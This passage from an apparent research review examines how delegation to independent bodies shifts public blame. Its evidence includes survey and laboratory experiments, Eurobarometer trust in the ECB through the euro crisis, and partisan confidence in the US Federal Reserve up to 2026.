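The two papers use the same participants, so new data cannot explain the change. It may come partly from what each paper compared, since the January result is about EU dominance and the April result is about EU involvement. The design also required a correction, because each party in a pair was running in a separate imaginary election. The experiment is good evidence that voters punish governments for bank rescues, but until it is clear which analysis is right, it is poor evidence about whether supranational supervision reduces that punishment.

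The April paper's one finding about domestic insulation is that EU involvement helped governments more among people who did not know that Germany had an independent bank regulator, BaFin. The recovery in that group was 22%. This fits the researchers' expectation that well-informed citizens already blame the government less, leaving less blame for the EU to absorb. In January, though, they had found that knowing about BaFin made no difference.

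Politicians' pay is a test of delegation on an issue where people strongly suspect self-interest. Britain and Sweden have let independent bodies set it, and Denmark set up a commission in 2014 to propose changes. Pedersen and Pedersen (2019), in *Citizen Attitudes on Politicians’ Pay*, described a commission to about 2,000 Danes. Participants read either that members of parliament had appointed it and most of its members were former politicians, or that it was completely independent and consisted of labour market experts. The commission proposed either a rise or a cut in politicians' pay.

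Support for a rise was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the political commission proposed it, and 0.30 when the independent commission did. Support for a cut was 0.68 in both cases. Delegation therefore made a rise slightly less unpopular, but most people still opposed it. Neither the type of commission nor the proposal changed respondents' trust in politicians, whether measured as belief in their good intentions or in their competence.

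The Danes' estimates of political influence help to explain this. On average, respondents rated members of parliament's influence on the independent commission's proposal at 0.37 when it proposed a cut and 0.56 when it proposed a rise, although the commission had the same members and legal position in both cases. People seem to have assumed that politicians must have been behind a result that suited them. If citizens treat other agencies in the same way, they will doubt an agency's independence most when it makes a decision they dislike. Politicians would then keep much of the blame, and the agency would lose some of its reputation for impartiality.

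Politicians who openly blame an agency also run the risk that voters will judge the excuse as well as the failure. *Judging the blame game* (Nowlan, 2025) studies how citizens react to blame shifting in public services. A laboratory experiment suggests that blame shifting can backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. The researchers attribute this to how spokespersons delivered the news. A minister who makes an unpopular decision and has the regulator announce it may therefore damage them both.

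### Where the blame goes

Most of these experiments measure how much politicians gain from delegation but not how much the agency loses. James and colleagues asked how much Normaltown's politicians were to blame, but did not ask about the unit or the firm. Sadeh and colleagues measured support for political parties, so the 11% that governments recovered in the April analysis is not a direct measure of opinion of the EU's supervisors. Pedersen and Pedersen measured trust in politicians but not in the commission. In Normaltown, the 4-point fall in blame of politicians is compatible with blame of the unit rising by 4 points, by 20 points or not at all, and these outcomes would have very different consequences for trust in the unit.

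In laboratory experiments, Bartling and Fischbacher, Oexl and Grossman, and Garofalo and Rott measured punishment of the delegate or messenger, and all three pairs found that it could rise. In Zurich, it rose by 3.21 points, slightly more than punishment of the dictator fell. Piatak, Mohr and Leland used an experiment to compare how far citizens hold local governments and private contractors accountable for failures in public services.

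Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, come closer to the case of a public agency. They told 2,277 people in Germany that satisfaction with street cleaning was either improving or declining, and asked how responsible the mayor and the municipal service unit were. Respondents held the unit highly responsible in both cases. They held the mayor less responsible, but more responsible for improvement than for decline. The mayor gained this advantage without having to change any law or shift any blame.

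People who hold an agency responsible for its successes may come to trust it more, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they hold it responsible only for failures. But respondents were more willing to sanction the unit and the mayor than to reward them, and their view of who was responsible affected sanctions more than rewards. An agency with as many successes as failures might therefore lose support over time.

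People may also blame an institution for a decision without distrusting the institution itself. Someone who fines a delegate or wants to sanction a street-cleaning unit may be withdrawing only what Easton called specific support. Receivers in the Zurich game could also fine the delegate on the spot, a remedy that citizens lack. Angry citizens may instead trust the agency less, or press politicians to remove its protection, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to find out.

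An agency may also be unable to reduce the blame by explaining its conduct. *Public Accountability beyond Institutional Control* examined failures by private firms in areas where public institutions are supposed to contain risks to the whole system. Citizens blamed the institutions if they strongly believed that the institutions had helped cause the crisis and could have controlled it, and blamed them more if they thought the institutions had a duty to prevent such crises. The blame did not depend on how well the institutions accounted for their conduct.

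## The European Central Bank in the euro crisis

The ECB sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and supervises Europe's largest banks. It took over supervision in November 2014, after six years in which it had kept banks afloat, bought the debts of struggling governments and pressed some of those governments to change their policies. Public trust in it collapsed over the same years. Few public bodies have stronger protection from politicians, but most researchers who have studied the collapse attribute it more to the economy than to resentment of that insulation.

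### Protection by treaty

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids ECB officials from taking instructions from any government or EU institution, and forbids governments from trying to influence them. The six members of the ECB's executive board each serve a single eight-year term. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member early, for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and only the ECB's own governing bodies can ask it to. The president answers questions in the European Parliament four times a year, but the Parliament cannot dismiss her. *The End Justifies the Means?* (Rehm and Ulrich, 2025) describes the ECB as the most independent institution in the EU.

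These rules are also unusually hard to change. The US Congress and the British Parliament can rewrite their central banks' statutes, but changing the ECB's main protections requires every member state to agree. Even a Greek party that won every seat in the Greek parliament could not change them alone.

Rehm and Ulrich argue that the ECB's legitimacy depends on its results because citizens cannot punish the people who run it. *Crisis and Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank* (Roth, Gros and Nowak-Lehmann, 2014) cites interviews in which ECB policymakers said they relied on citizens' trust to resist pressure from politicians. Ehrmann offers some evidence for this, citing his earlier work with Marcel Fratzscher, which found that national politicians were more likely to press the ECB for looser policy when public trust in it was low, especially if their own economy was growing slowly.

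### Decisions that created losers

An ordinary change in interest rates applies to the whole euro area, and few people see it as aimed at them. From 2010 the ECB made decisions that singled out particular countries.

In May 2010 the European Central Bank (ECB) began to buy the bonds of heavily indebted euro governments. A bond pays a fixed sum each year, so its yield falls when its price rises. A bond that pays €6 a year yields 6% at a price of €100 and 5% at €120, ignoring the final repayment. When the ECB bought Greek or Portuguese bonds, it raised their price and lowered those governments' borrowing costs. Taxpayers in other countries took on part of the risk that the governments would not repay.

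The treaty bans the ECB from lending to governments directly, so it bought government bonds from investors instead. Many Germans saw little difference. Axel Weber, the head of the Bundesbank, resigned over the purchases, and his successor, Jens Weidmann, called them "tantamount to financing governments by printing banknotes". The ECB went further, offering potentially unlimited purchases in 2012 and beginning to buy government bonds across most of the euro area in 2015. By 2023 the crisis measures had added about €4 trillion to its balance sheet, according to Rehm and Ulrich. Opponents challenged the purchases in court, and in May 2020 Germany's constitutional court threatened to bar the Bundesbank from taking part unless the ECB showed that the purchases were proportionate.

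The ECB also pressured governments in private. In November 2010, Irish banks were surviving on emergency loans from Ireland's central bank, which the ECB had the power to stop. The ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to the Irish finance minister that the ECB would allow further loans only if the government requested a bailout and committed to budget cuts, economic reforms and a restructuring of the banks. Ireland applied two days later. The ECB did not publish the letter until 2014.

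In August 2011, investors were selling Italian bonds. ECB president Jean-Claude Trichet and Mario Draghi, who was about to succeed him, wrote to Silvio Berlusconi's government asking it to balance the budget a year earlier than planned, open up local public services to competition and loosen the rules on wage bargaining and dismissal. A few days later the ECB began buying Italian bonds. The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* published the letter in September, so Italians could read what unelected officials had asked of their government.

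The ECB had a more public role in the bailouts. With the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund, it formed what became known as the troika, which sent officials to Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus to check whether governments had made the promised cuts. Each new loan instalment depended on the result.

In June 2015, Greeks were withdrawing their savings, and their banks could pay out only because the Greek central bank kept lending to them. On 28 June, after the government had called a referendum on its creditors' terms, the ECB refused to raise the limit on those loans. The government closed the banks the next day and restricted cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Many Greeks saw the ECB's refusal as an attempt to influence the vote. The ECB's defenders replied that its rules allowed emergency loans only to solvent banks, and that Greek banks' solvency now depended on a deal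 with creditors.

These choices all created winners and losers, and they drew close attention in the countries concerned. Chang argues in *The World's Most Powerful Technocratic Organization* that the ECB's tasks had stronger redistributive effects after the financial crisis, and asks whether its accountability kept pace. Heldt and Mueller (2018) report in *The Complex Relationship between Independence and Accountability* that the ECB's interference in countries' domestic affairs and its new role in bank supervision drew "massive public criticism". Criticism from politicians, newspapers and protesters is easy to find, but it may not reflect what most people thought.

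### Trust since 1999

The European Commission's regular opinion survey, the Eurobarometer, has asked people since 1999 whether they tend to trust the ECB. Eickmeier and Petersen (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Central Bank Trust*, averaged the answers for seven euro countries. Trust peaked above 60% in the early years, fell to 30% by the mid-2010s, and recovered to around half by 2024.

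Net trust is more useful for comparing countries. Roth and colleagues calculated it for the first twelve euro countries from spring 2008, just before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, to November 2012. The starting figures for Spain and Greece below are calculated from the changes and final shares they report.

| Net trust in the ECB | Spring 2008 | November 2012 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
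| Twelve countries together | +29 | −16 | −45 |
| Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain | +34 | −50 | −84 |
| The other eight | +27 | −7 | −34 |
| Spain | +40 | −58 | −98 |
| Greece | +1 | −64 | −65 |

Net trust in the ECB fell by 67 points in Ireland and 52 in Portugal, but only by 17 in Austria and 14 in France. Trust in the bank had risen and fallen together in the four hardest-hit countries and the other eight, but the two groups diverged after May 2010, when the debt crisis took hold. From late 2010 a majority in the four distrusted the ECB, and a year later so did a narrow majority in the other eight.

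The order of events rules out some explanations for the fall in trust. Net trust across the twelve countries first turned negative in early 2009, more than a year before the ECB began buying government bonds under its crisis programme. It recovered later that year and then fell again. Irish voters may have heard rumours of pressure from the ECB, but they could not read Trichet's letter until 2014. The ECB limited lending to Greek banks in June 2015, after euro-area trust had passed its low point. These two decisions, among the ECB's harshest, therefore cannot have caused much of the original fall, although they may have slowed the recovery.

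Trust in the ECB recovered gradually after reaching its lowest point in spring 2014, according to *Citizens’ attitudes towards the ECB, the euro and Economic and Monetary Union* (Bergbauer, Hernborg and colleagues, 2020), an article by ECB staff. In autumn 2019, 42% of people in the euro area trusted the bank and 44% did not. Trust in the European Commission and the European Parliament had fallen less, and since 2017 more people had trusted them than distrusted them. Support for both the bank and the euro held fairly steady in the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Slovakia, but in Ireland, Greece, Spain, Portugal and Cyprus it fell sharply and then largely recovered.

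Trust in the ECB rose further during the pandemic, even though the bank was again buying bonds on a large scale. It then changed little in the Eurobarometer during the inflation of 2022 and 2023, unlike British satisfaction with the Bank of England. However, the ECB's own monthly consumer survey, which asks for a score from 0 to 10, recorded a drop. Ehrmann suggests that differences in wording and answer options may explain why the results differ. By autumn 2023, net trust had still not returned to its level in the bank's first decade.

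In spring 2025, the European Commission (2025) reported that 52% of Europeans trusted the EU, the highest share since 2007, and that 52% trusted the Commission, while only 36% trusted their national government. A year later, 51% trusted the EU, and 82% of people in the euro area supported the euro, according to Investor.bg's *82% от хората в еврозоната подкрепят еврото* (2026), a Bulgarian news report on the spring 2026 Eurobarometer. Trust in the ECB has usually moved with trust in the EU, so it has probably stayed well above its 2014 level.

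### Unemployment as an explanation

Roth and Gros (2010) found in *The financial crisis and citizen trust in the European Central Bank* that growth and inflation hardly affected trust in the ECB before 2008, but that trust followed growth closely once the recession began. Trust did not fully recover when growth returned in 2009, which Roth and Gros took to mean that citizens put much of the blame for the downturn on the bank.

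Ehrmann, Stracca and Soudan (2012), in *Explaining EU citizens' trust in the ECB in normal and crisis times*, studied the fall in trust in the ECB up to spring 2010. The factors that had shaped trust before the crisis explained most of the fall, as economies shrank and people lost trust in European institutions generally. Trust in the ECB also fell more where banks were in worse trouble, and they suggest that the public associated the ECB with those banks. Their analysis ends just as the bond purchases started, so the fall they studied came before the ECB did the things that made it so controversial.

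Roth and colleagues looked at the later years as well. They had 305 observations for their twelve countries between 1999 and 2012, and they estimated an equation of this form:

net trust in the ECB = a constant for each country + a × unemployment + b × inflation + c × growth + other factors

The constant absorbs permanent differences between countries, such as a Finnish habit of trusting institutions, so the equation compares Spain when unemployment was high with Spain when it was low, rather than with Finland. Before the crisis, unemployment had no significant relationship with trust. From autumn 2008 to the end of 2012, each additional point of unemployment was associated with a fall of 5.5 points in net trust.

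That is a very large effect. To show roughly how well it fits the four countries that suffered most, the table compares each country's fall in trust with its rise in unemployment multiplied by 5.5.

| Country | Rise in unemployment, spring 2008 to November 2012 (points) | Fall in net trust implied by unemployment alone | Actual fall in net trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 16.6 | 91 | 98 |
| Greece | 17.5 | 96 | 65 |
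| Ireland | 10.0 | 55 | 67 |
| Portugal | 7.5 | 41 | 52 |

Trust in the ECB fell slightly more than unemployment implies in three of the countries, but much less in Greece, which had been under the troika's supervision the longest. The Greek result seems to count against the view that the troika was the main grievance. But Greek opinion of the ECB was evenly split to begin with, so the 96-point fall that unemployment implies would have required almost every Greek to distrust it.

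The fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because these four countries largely determined the estimate. When Roth and colleagues left out Spain and Ireland, the effect dropped to 2.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out all four gave the same figure, with a standard error of 3.14, so the eight remaining countries provide little evidence either way. The link between unemployment and trust was also weak before May 2011, and a 2012 study by Sébastien Wälti likewise found little connection in the first two years of the crisis.

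A more serious difficulty is that the ECB may have been partly responsible for the unemployment. Spain, Greece, Ireland and Portugal had high unemployment, bailouts, spending cuts and pressure from the ECB in the same few years. The ECB was one of the institutions that insisted on the cuts, and many people there believed the cuts had caused the unemployment. The ECB also raised interest rates twice in 2011, when about a fifth of Spanish workers had no job. If someone lost her job because of those decisions and then stopped trusting the ECB, a regression would attribute her distrust to unemployment, even though she was judging the bank's policies.

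Surveys of individuals support the regression results. Bergbauer and colleagues found that, among people who were very dissatisfied with their household's finances in late 2019, just over 10% both trusted the ECB and supported the euro. Most of the rest distrusted the bank, but a little over a third of the whole group did so while still supporting the euro. Farvaque, Hayat and Mihailov (2016), in *Who Supports the ECB?*, concluded from surveys between 1999 and 2015 that personal characteristics generally mattered more for support than macroeconomic indicators. This limits how much a national unemployment rate can explain, since two people in the same town can hold opposite views of the bank.

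### One opinion about all of Europe

Rehm and Ulrich think the public does not really have a separate opinion of the ECB. They combined 50 Eurobarometer surveys from 1999 to 2023, calculated the share of people who trusted the bank in each euro country each year, and tested explanations for it.

The first model included only inflation and the interest rate on government debt, which bond purchases were supposed to affect most directly. Trust was 1.3 points lower for each point by which inflation missed the 2% target, while interest rates on government debt made no significant difference. Together the two accounted for only 13% of the changes in trust within countries over time. Adding unemployment, growth, government debt and the euro's exchange rate raised the share to 62%. Trust was 1.4 points lower for each additional point of unemployment, and 0.3 points lower when government debt rose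 by one point of national income. Adding trust in the European Commission and the European Parliament raised the share to 89%, and neither inflation nor the economy had a significant effect any longer.

They conclude that people place a single level of trust in the EU as a system, and that this trust depends on the national economy rather than on contested ECB policies. Consistent with this, trust rose during the pandemic while the bank was buying more bonds than ever. Eickmeier and Petersen found something similar in a survey of more than 4,000 German households, who rated their trust in the ECB from 0 to 10. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in trust in political institutions was associated with a 1.2-point difference in trust in the ECB, compared with only 0.14 points for trust in other people.

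This is the best argument against the resentment account, because resentment of an unaccountable central bank should lower trust in the central bank in particular. But Rehm and Ulrich's test would miss some kinds of resentment. It included inflation and government borrowing costs, which bond purchases may affect, but no direct measure of the contested policies. A Bavarian pensioner who thinks the ECB is giving his money to Italy may not care about either figure. The equation also leaves out the letters, the troika and the closing of Greek banks. Ehrmann also cites a study by Maarten van Rooij and Jakob de Haan that found that unconventional measures tend to lower trust in central banks.

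The third step of their test may also hide an effect of the ECB's actions. If an Irish voter learns about Trichet's letter, becomes angry with "Europe", and stops trusting the ECB, the Commission and the Parliament, the ECB has caused all three losses of trust. But once the equation controls for her distrust of the other two bodies, it shows no effect of the ECB's actions. The result would be the same if her anger had begun with the Commission.

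The Eurobarometer probably makes trust in the three bodies look more similar than it is, because it asks about them one after another. Bergbauer and colleagues warn that people without distinct opinions may simply repeat their previous answer. People do distinguish between the euro and the ECB, however. Support for the euro stayed high throughout the crisis and reached 76% in autumn 2019, when only 42% trusted the ECB. From 2013 to 2016, the largest group in the euro area supported the currency but distrusted the ECB. Easton's distinction helps explain this, since many people seem to have turned against the ECB while remaining attached to the euro.

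### Distrust and lack of control

Of these studies, only *Accountability and independent central banks* (Kaltenthaler, Anderson and Miller, 2010) was designed to test whether people distrust the ECB because they cannot control it. It compared that explanation with a simpler one, that people dislike the bank's policies, and found that distrust depended on the belief that the bank could not be relied on to carry out the duties Europeans had given it.

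Supporters of the resentment account can cite this result, since doubts about whether an institution will do its duty are more worrying when nobody can make it do so. But the result does not show that people objected to the bank's independence itself. Someone may doubt that the police will investigate a burglary without objecting to the rule that stops ministers from directing investigations. The study also used data from before the crisis, when most people with an opinion trusted the ECB and its decisions rarely made headlines. It cannot show whether people resented the bank's independence more after it began bargaining with their governments.

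Bergbauer and colleagues found that the share of people with no opinion of the ECB shrank during the crisis. Greater public attention to the bank led many people to form their first opinion of it during a recession.

### Elected parliaments in the same crisis

If the resentment account is right, people should lose less trust in those responsible when they can vote them out. The Eurobarometer asked the same people in Spain and Greece about their national parliament, the European Parliament and the ECB, so trust in the three can be compared directly. The table shows how net trust in each changed between spring 2008 and November 2014.

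| Change in net trust (points) | Spain | Greece | Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | −88 | −55 | −76 | −40 |
| European Commission | −74 | −62 | −67 | −22 |
| European Parliament | −77 | −54 | −61 | −22 |
| National parliament | −94 | −69 | −79 | +1 |

In Spain and Greece, the elected national parliament lost more trust than the ECB. Greece is the better comparison because both institutions started with net trust of about zero. The Greek parliament then lost 14 points more than the ECB. In Spain, the parliament started about 20 points below the ECB and still lost slightly more. By November 2014, only 10% of Spaniards and 14% of Greeks trusted their parliament.

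Voters in Spain and Greece could not remove the ECB's leaders, but they could vote out their own governments. Spaniards did so in November 2011, and Greeks voted twice in 2012. Neither country's parliament regained its old level of trust afterwards, which suggests that the power to remove decision makers does not protect an institution's reputation in a crisis.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Spain's parliament lost trust for domestic reasons, including corruption scandals in the main parties. And many Greeks and Spaniards may have turned against their parliaments because they thought the troika made the real decisions. A parliament that passes cuts it did not design can do little for voters who want them reversed. In that case, the ECB's power caused some of the parliaments' loss of trust, and counting that loss against the elected institutions makes the bank look better than it should.

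The pattern was almost the reverse in the other eight countries, where net trust in national parliaments rose by one point and net trust in the ECB fell by 40. Germans trusted their parliament more during the crisis than before it. Unemployment cannot easily explain why an unelected bank lost more trust than elected parliaments in these countries, which had suffered least from the recession.

### German savers and southern debtors

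In the debtor countries of Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, people complained that the ECB had done too little to help and had demanded cuts in return. People in the creditor countries of Germany, the Netherlands and Austria complained that it had helped others excessively, at the expense of savers.

In Germany, the popular newspaper *Bild* ran a headline saying the ECB was writing a blank cheque for debtor states. In 2015 the heads of the German and Dutch central banks accused the ECB of letting governments avoid unpopular reforms. Savers objected to low interest rates, which hurt them more after June 2014, when the ECB began charging commercial banks to hold their spare money. In 2016 the German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, held the ECB partly responsible for the electoral success of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. The purchases also had a visible cost, since the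 Bundesbank made a large loss in 2023 and stopped contributing to the federal budget.

Some of this criticism was probably meant to shift blame. A German finance minister who blamed the ECB for low returns did not have to explain his own budget, and debtor governments could blame it for cuts they had agreed to. The ECB had no voters in Germany or the debtor countries to defend it.

German anger seems to have reduced trust in the ECB less than southern hardship did. In the eight less affected countries, net trust fell less than half as much as in the other four. But the countries still differed in late 2019. Bergbauer and colleagues report that Germany, Austria and Luxembourg were then the only euro countries where net trust in the ECB was lower than net trust in the national government. Across the euro area, net trust in the ECB was 23 points higher than in national governments. In most of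 the south, people had regained some trust in the bank as their economies grew, and they still thought poorly of their governments.

Rehm and Ulrich found slight support for the savers' complaint. Lower interest rates on government debt went with slightly less trust in all three EU bodies taken together, about one point for each percentage point. They suggest that citizens in countries with sound public finances may have seen the ECB's policy as encouraging others to overspend. The link could equally reflect dislike of low returns on savings. The effect was small and disappeared when they looked at shorter periods, so it is weak evidence.

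In the German household survey, Eickmeier and Petersen asked people what mattered for their trust in the ECB. Those who cared most about stable prices and decisions based on rules and evidence trusted it more than average, while those who cared most about the integrity of its leaders, honest communication and concern for ordinary people trusted it less. The differences were modest, at most 0.4 points on a scale of 0 to 10 for a typical difference in what people valued. Insulation is meant to assure the public of expertise and freedom from electoral pressure, but that assurance appeals mainly to people who already trust the bank.

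In a Dutch survey by Nicole Brouwer and Jakob de Haan, which Ehrmann cites, customers whose bank had been bailed out during the financial crisis trusted the ECB more than others did, apparently out of gratitude. People in the same country therefore judged the ECB differently depending on whether they had benefited from the rescues, as one would expect when an agency's choices affect who gains and who loses.

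### The part due to insulation

Comparing the ECB with the European Parliament gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in trust might be due to insulation. The Parliament is also an EU institution and faced the same recession, but voters elect it. Across the twelve countries, net trust in the ECB fell by 49 points between spring 2008 and November 2014, while net trust in the Parliament fell by 33. About 16 points, or a third of the ECB's fall, were therefore specific to the ECB. This share was a fifth in the four hardest-hit countries (15 of 76 points) and nearly half in the other eight (18 of 40).

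Insulation is unlikely to account for all of those 16 points. The gap also reflects every other difference between the ECB and the Parliament, including the ECB's association with failing banks, the interest rates it set and its place in the troika. Many savers would have been just as angry about low rates if a committee of finance ministers had set them. The European Commission lost 32 points, almost exactly as much as the Parliament, even though voters do not elect it and governments may not instruct its members. In the four hardest-hit countries, the Commission lost 6 points more than the Parliament. That might reflect its weaker link with voters, but it had also been part of the troika.

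The estimate could be too low if anger with the ECB spread to the European Parliament, as it did for the imaginary Irish voter, because the ECB would then have caused some of the Parliament's loss of trust. No study has measured this spillover. But the Parliament was already losing trust in early 2009, before the troika existed, so the ECB can hardly have caused most of the fall.

The slow recovery of trust in the ECB suggests an effect of insulation more strongly than the fall does. Trust in the Commission and the Parliament was positive again by 2017, after an election in 2014 and a change of Commission. Mario Draghi remained president of the ECB until October 2019, and no vote could have removed him earlier. However, he kept interest rates below zero until he left, and German savers would have complained about any president who did so.

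Insulation may have had a larger effect on trust through the decisions it made possible. Roth and colleagues argue that independence helped the ECB keep supporting government bond markets despite strong opposition, and that this support stabilised the euro area. Politicians who answered to German voters might well have stopped the support. If Roth and colleagues are right, the bank's independence made some Germans trust it less but also helped bring about the economic recovery in which Spaniards and Portuguese began to trust it again.

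## The US Federal Reserve and party loyalty, 2001-2026

Opinion of the ECB varied most between countries. In the United States, opinion of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) differs by party and shifts when the presidency changes hands. If insulation kept party loyalty out of people's judgement of the Fed, a new president would make little difference to their trust in it. The president nominates the Fed's chair for a four-year term but cannot tell the Fed where to set interest rates, and a new president usually inherits a chair whom a predecessor chose. Donald Trump, for example, nominated Jerome Powell, who stayed on as chair under Joe Biden.

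### Trust that follows the White House

Every April, Gallup polls about 1,000 Americans on how much confidence they have in the Fed chair to do or recommend the right thing for the economy. Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, pooled 22,869 responses from 2001 to 2023. They counted people who leaned towards a party as its supporters, and compared people interviewed in the same year, adjusting for gender, age, education and income.

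Supporters of the president's party were 24 percentage points more likely than independents to have "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in the Fed chair. Supporters of the opposition party were only 4 points more likely than independents, so the gap between the parties was about 20 points. College graduates were 11 points more likely to be confident than non-graduates, and men were 4 points more likely than women, so party mattered more than education or sex.

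Gallup's April question is about the chair. In 2017, 2019 and 2021, the University of Michigan asked people in its consumer survey whether they had more or less confidence in the Fed itself than five years earlier. Supporters of the president's party were 15 points less likely than independents to say their confidence had fallen. People whose party holds the White House may feel better about everything, so Binder and colleagues also controlled for confidence in insurers, brokers and credit unions, which reduced the effect of party by less than a fifth.

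The Gallup results look less stable when split by period. The table shows how much more likely each group was than independents to have confidence in the chair.

| Period | President's party (points) | Opposition (points) | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | +23 | +7 | 16 |
| 2009–2019 | +24 | +4 | 20 |
| 2020–2023 | +26 | −6 | 31 |

The gap in trust between supporters of the president's party and the opposition doubled, almost entirely because the opposition lost confidence. Until 2019 independents trusted the chair least, and from 2020 the opposition did. But Biden was president for three of the four surveys in the last period, so "the opposition" mostly meant Republicans. The figures cannot show whether opposition supporters in general became more hostile to the Fed or whether Republicans turned against it for their own reasons, such as the inflation that began in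 2021.

Party loyalty also explains little about the overall level of confidence. Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2025) lists confidence in Powell at 58% in April 2020 and 36% in April 2023. The Fed's legal position did not change over that period, and the fall resembles the drop in satisfaction with the Bank of England when prices rose.

Trump began criticising Powell on Twitter in 2019. Binder and colleagues checked both surveys for a resulting loss of trust in the Fed among Trump's supporters. They found none during his first term, when Republicans went on trusting the Fed more than Democrats did.

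Many Americans also suspect the Fed of taking sides, despite its independence. Binder and colleagues describe an April 2024 household survey by Kuang, Weber and Xie in which Republicans thought the Fed favoured Democrats and Democrats thought it favoured Republicans. Republicans said they would trust the Fed more if Trump won that year's election, and Democrats said they would trust it less. In a similar survey in 2025, people who believed the Fed favoured their own party trusted it more and expected lower inflation.

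### The experiment of January 2025

Binder and colleagues then ran a survey experiment whose plan they had publicly registered in advance. They questioned 3,145 people on the online platform Prolific, about half on 15 January 2025 and the rest on 25 January, shortly before and after Trump's second inauguration. One group read nothing about the Fed, and each of the other four read a different short text. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, their trust in the Fed's ability to stabilise inflation and their belief that it was independent of political interference.

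Among people who had read nothing, average trust in the Fed rose from 4.4 before Trump's second inauguration to 5.1 after it for Democrats, from 4.1 to 4.7 for Republicans, and from 3.6 to 4.0 for independents. Republicans trusted the Fed less than Democrats did even though a Republican had won, which had not happened under George W. Bush or in Trump's first term.

The table shows each text's average effect in standard deviations of an underlying attitude that the researchers inferred from the ratings. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

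| What people read | Effect on trust | Effect on belief that the Fed is independent |
|---|---|---|
| The president nominates governors and the Senate approves them. Trump appointed Powell and Biden reappointed him. | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| The president nominates governors and the Senate approves them, on increasingly partisan lines. | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| The press has speculated that Trump might try to replace Powell early. | −0.03 | 0.00 |
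| The press has speculated about this, and Powell has said he would not resign if asked. | −0.03 | +0.08 |

Only three of the eight effects are statistically distinguishable from zero, and all three are negative. Reading that presidents of both parties had appointed Powell made Democrats in particular doubt the Fed's independence, perhaps because they learned that Trump had chosen him. Binder and colleagues had thought this information might reassure people. Reading about partisan votes in the Senate also lowered trust.

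No text did much to close the gap in trust between the parties. The gap was 0.21 standard deviations among people who had read nothing. The estimates imply a gap of 0.09 among people who read about partisan Senate votes, because Democrats lost more trust than Republicans. Among people who read that Powell would refuse to resign, they imply a gap of 0.57, because Democrats' trust rose and Republicans' fell. This would fit with the Fed becoming a party symbol by defying the president. However, the analysis compared each party with independents rather than with the other party, and neither comparison was significant, so this is only a hint worth testing again with a larger sample.

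The experiment is a limited test of insulation because none of the texts told people that governors serve 14-year terms or that the law limits the president's power to dismiss them. Three of the four texts also drew attention to politics around the Fed, and some people had probably heard the news already. The experiment shows that facts about appointments do not reassure people, but not whether facts about legal protection would.

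The answers about inflation are another reason to treat trust in the Fed and its credibility separately. Before reading anything, Democrats expected prices to rise by 6.0% over the next year, and Republicans expected them to fall by 0.4%, although Republicans trusted the Fed less. Few people mentioned monetary policy. Among those who thought the election would raise inflation, 3% did, while 42% mentioned tariffs. Among those who thought it would lower inflation, 5% did, while 48% mentioned Trump. In the Michigan data, too, supporters of the president's party expected inflation to be 2.3 points lower than the opposition did, and controlling for confidence in the Fed narrowed the gap only to 2.1 points. Like the Dutch respondents who thought price stability was the government's job, many Americans seem to hold the president responsible for inflation, so insulating the central bank does not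 stop them from judging prices along party lines.

### Whether the old pattern had broken

Binder and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. The inflation that began in 2021 may have done lasting damage to the Fed's reputation among Republicans, or Republicans may have become more sceptical of unelected experts in general since the pandemic. *A weird partisan pattern of trust in the Fed*, a report by the US public radio programme Planet Money, adds that Trump's supporters may have come to see Powell's Fed as an enemy. If so, it is unclear why Trump's attacks in 2019 had no such effect.

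A simpler possible explanation is timing. The Gallup surveys were in April, months after any inauguration, whereas the experiment ended five days after Trump's, so its participants were probably still judging the economy under Biden. Democrats rated the Fed's recent handling of inflation 4.6 out of 10, and Republicans rated it 3.3.

Gallup's next April survey partly supports this explanation. It also allows a comparison with elected politicians, for whom party loyalty should matter most. The table shows the share of each group with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in them on the economy.

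| April 2025 | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 89% | 37% | 8% |
| Republican leaders in Congress | 76% | 29% | 7% |
| Democratic leaders in Congress | 18% | 22% | 39% |
| Jerome Powell | 43% | 32% | 37% |

In spring 2025, Republicans were again slightly more confident in the Fed chair than Democrats were. The survey had only about 1,000 people, so a 6-point difference could easily be chance, but a gap of 20 or 30 points would very probably have shown up. Opinion of the Fed chair therefore hardly followed party at that point.

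The partisan gap was 81 points for Trump and averaged about 20 for Fed chairs between 2001 and 2023. Insulation may therefore weaken the effect of party loyalty without removing it. But besides his legal protection, Powell differs from a congressional leader because he never runs for office and many people know little about him. A fairer comparison would be with an agency whose head the president can dismiss at will, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, where party also affects opinion.

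### Attacks, an investigation and the polls

Trump soon turned on Powell again. In April 2025 he alarmed financial markets by threatening to fire Powell, then said he had no plan to do so. He later insulted Powell and called for his resignation. He also tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, but the Supreme Court later allowed her to stay while she fights her case. He put his economic adviser, Stephen Miran, on the Fed's board. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Powell. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Heads to First Rate Decision Under a Cloud* reported in June 2026 that the department had tentatively dropped it, though the prosecutor refused to rule out reopening it.

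The president's attacks on the Fed might have raised trust in it among his opponents, who would rally to an institution that stood up to him. Or they might have turned the Fed into a party symbol, which Democrats support and Republicans oppose because of who is attacking it. A rally would give an insulated agency new supporters without necessarily driving away the old ones, whereas a party symbol loses about as many supporters as it gains and may lose the rest at the next change of government.

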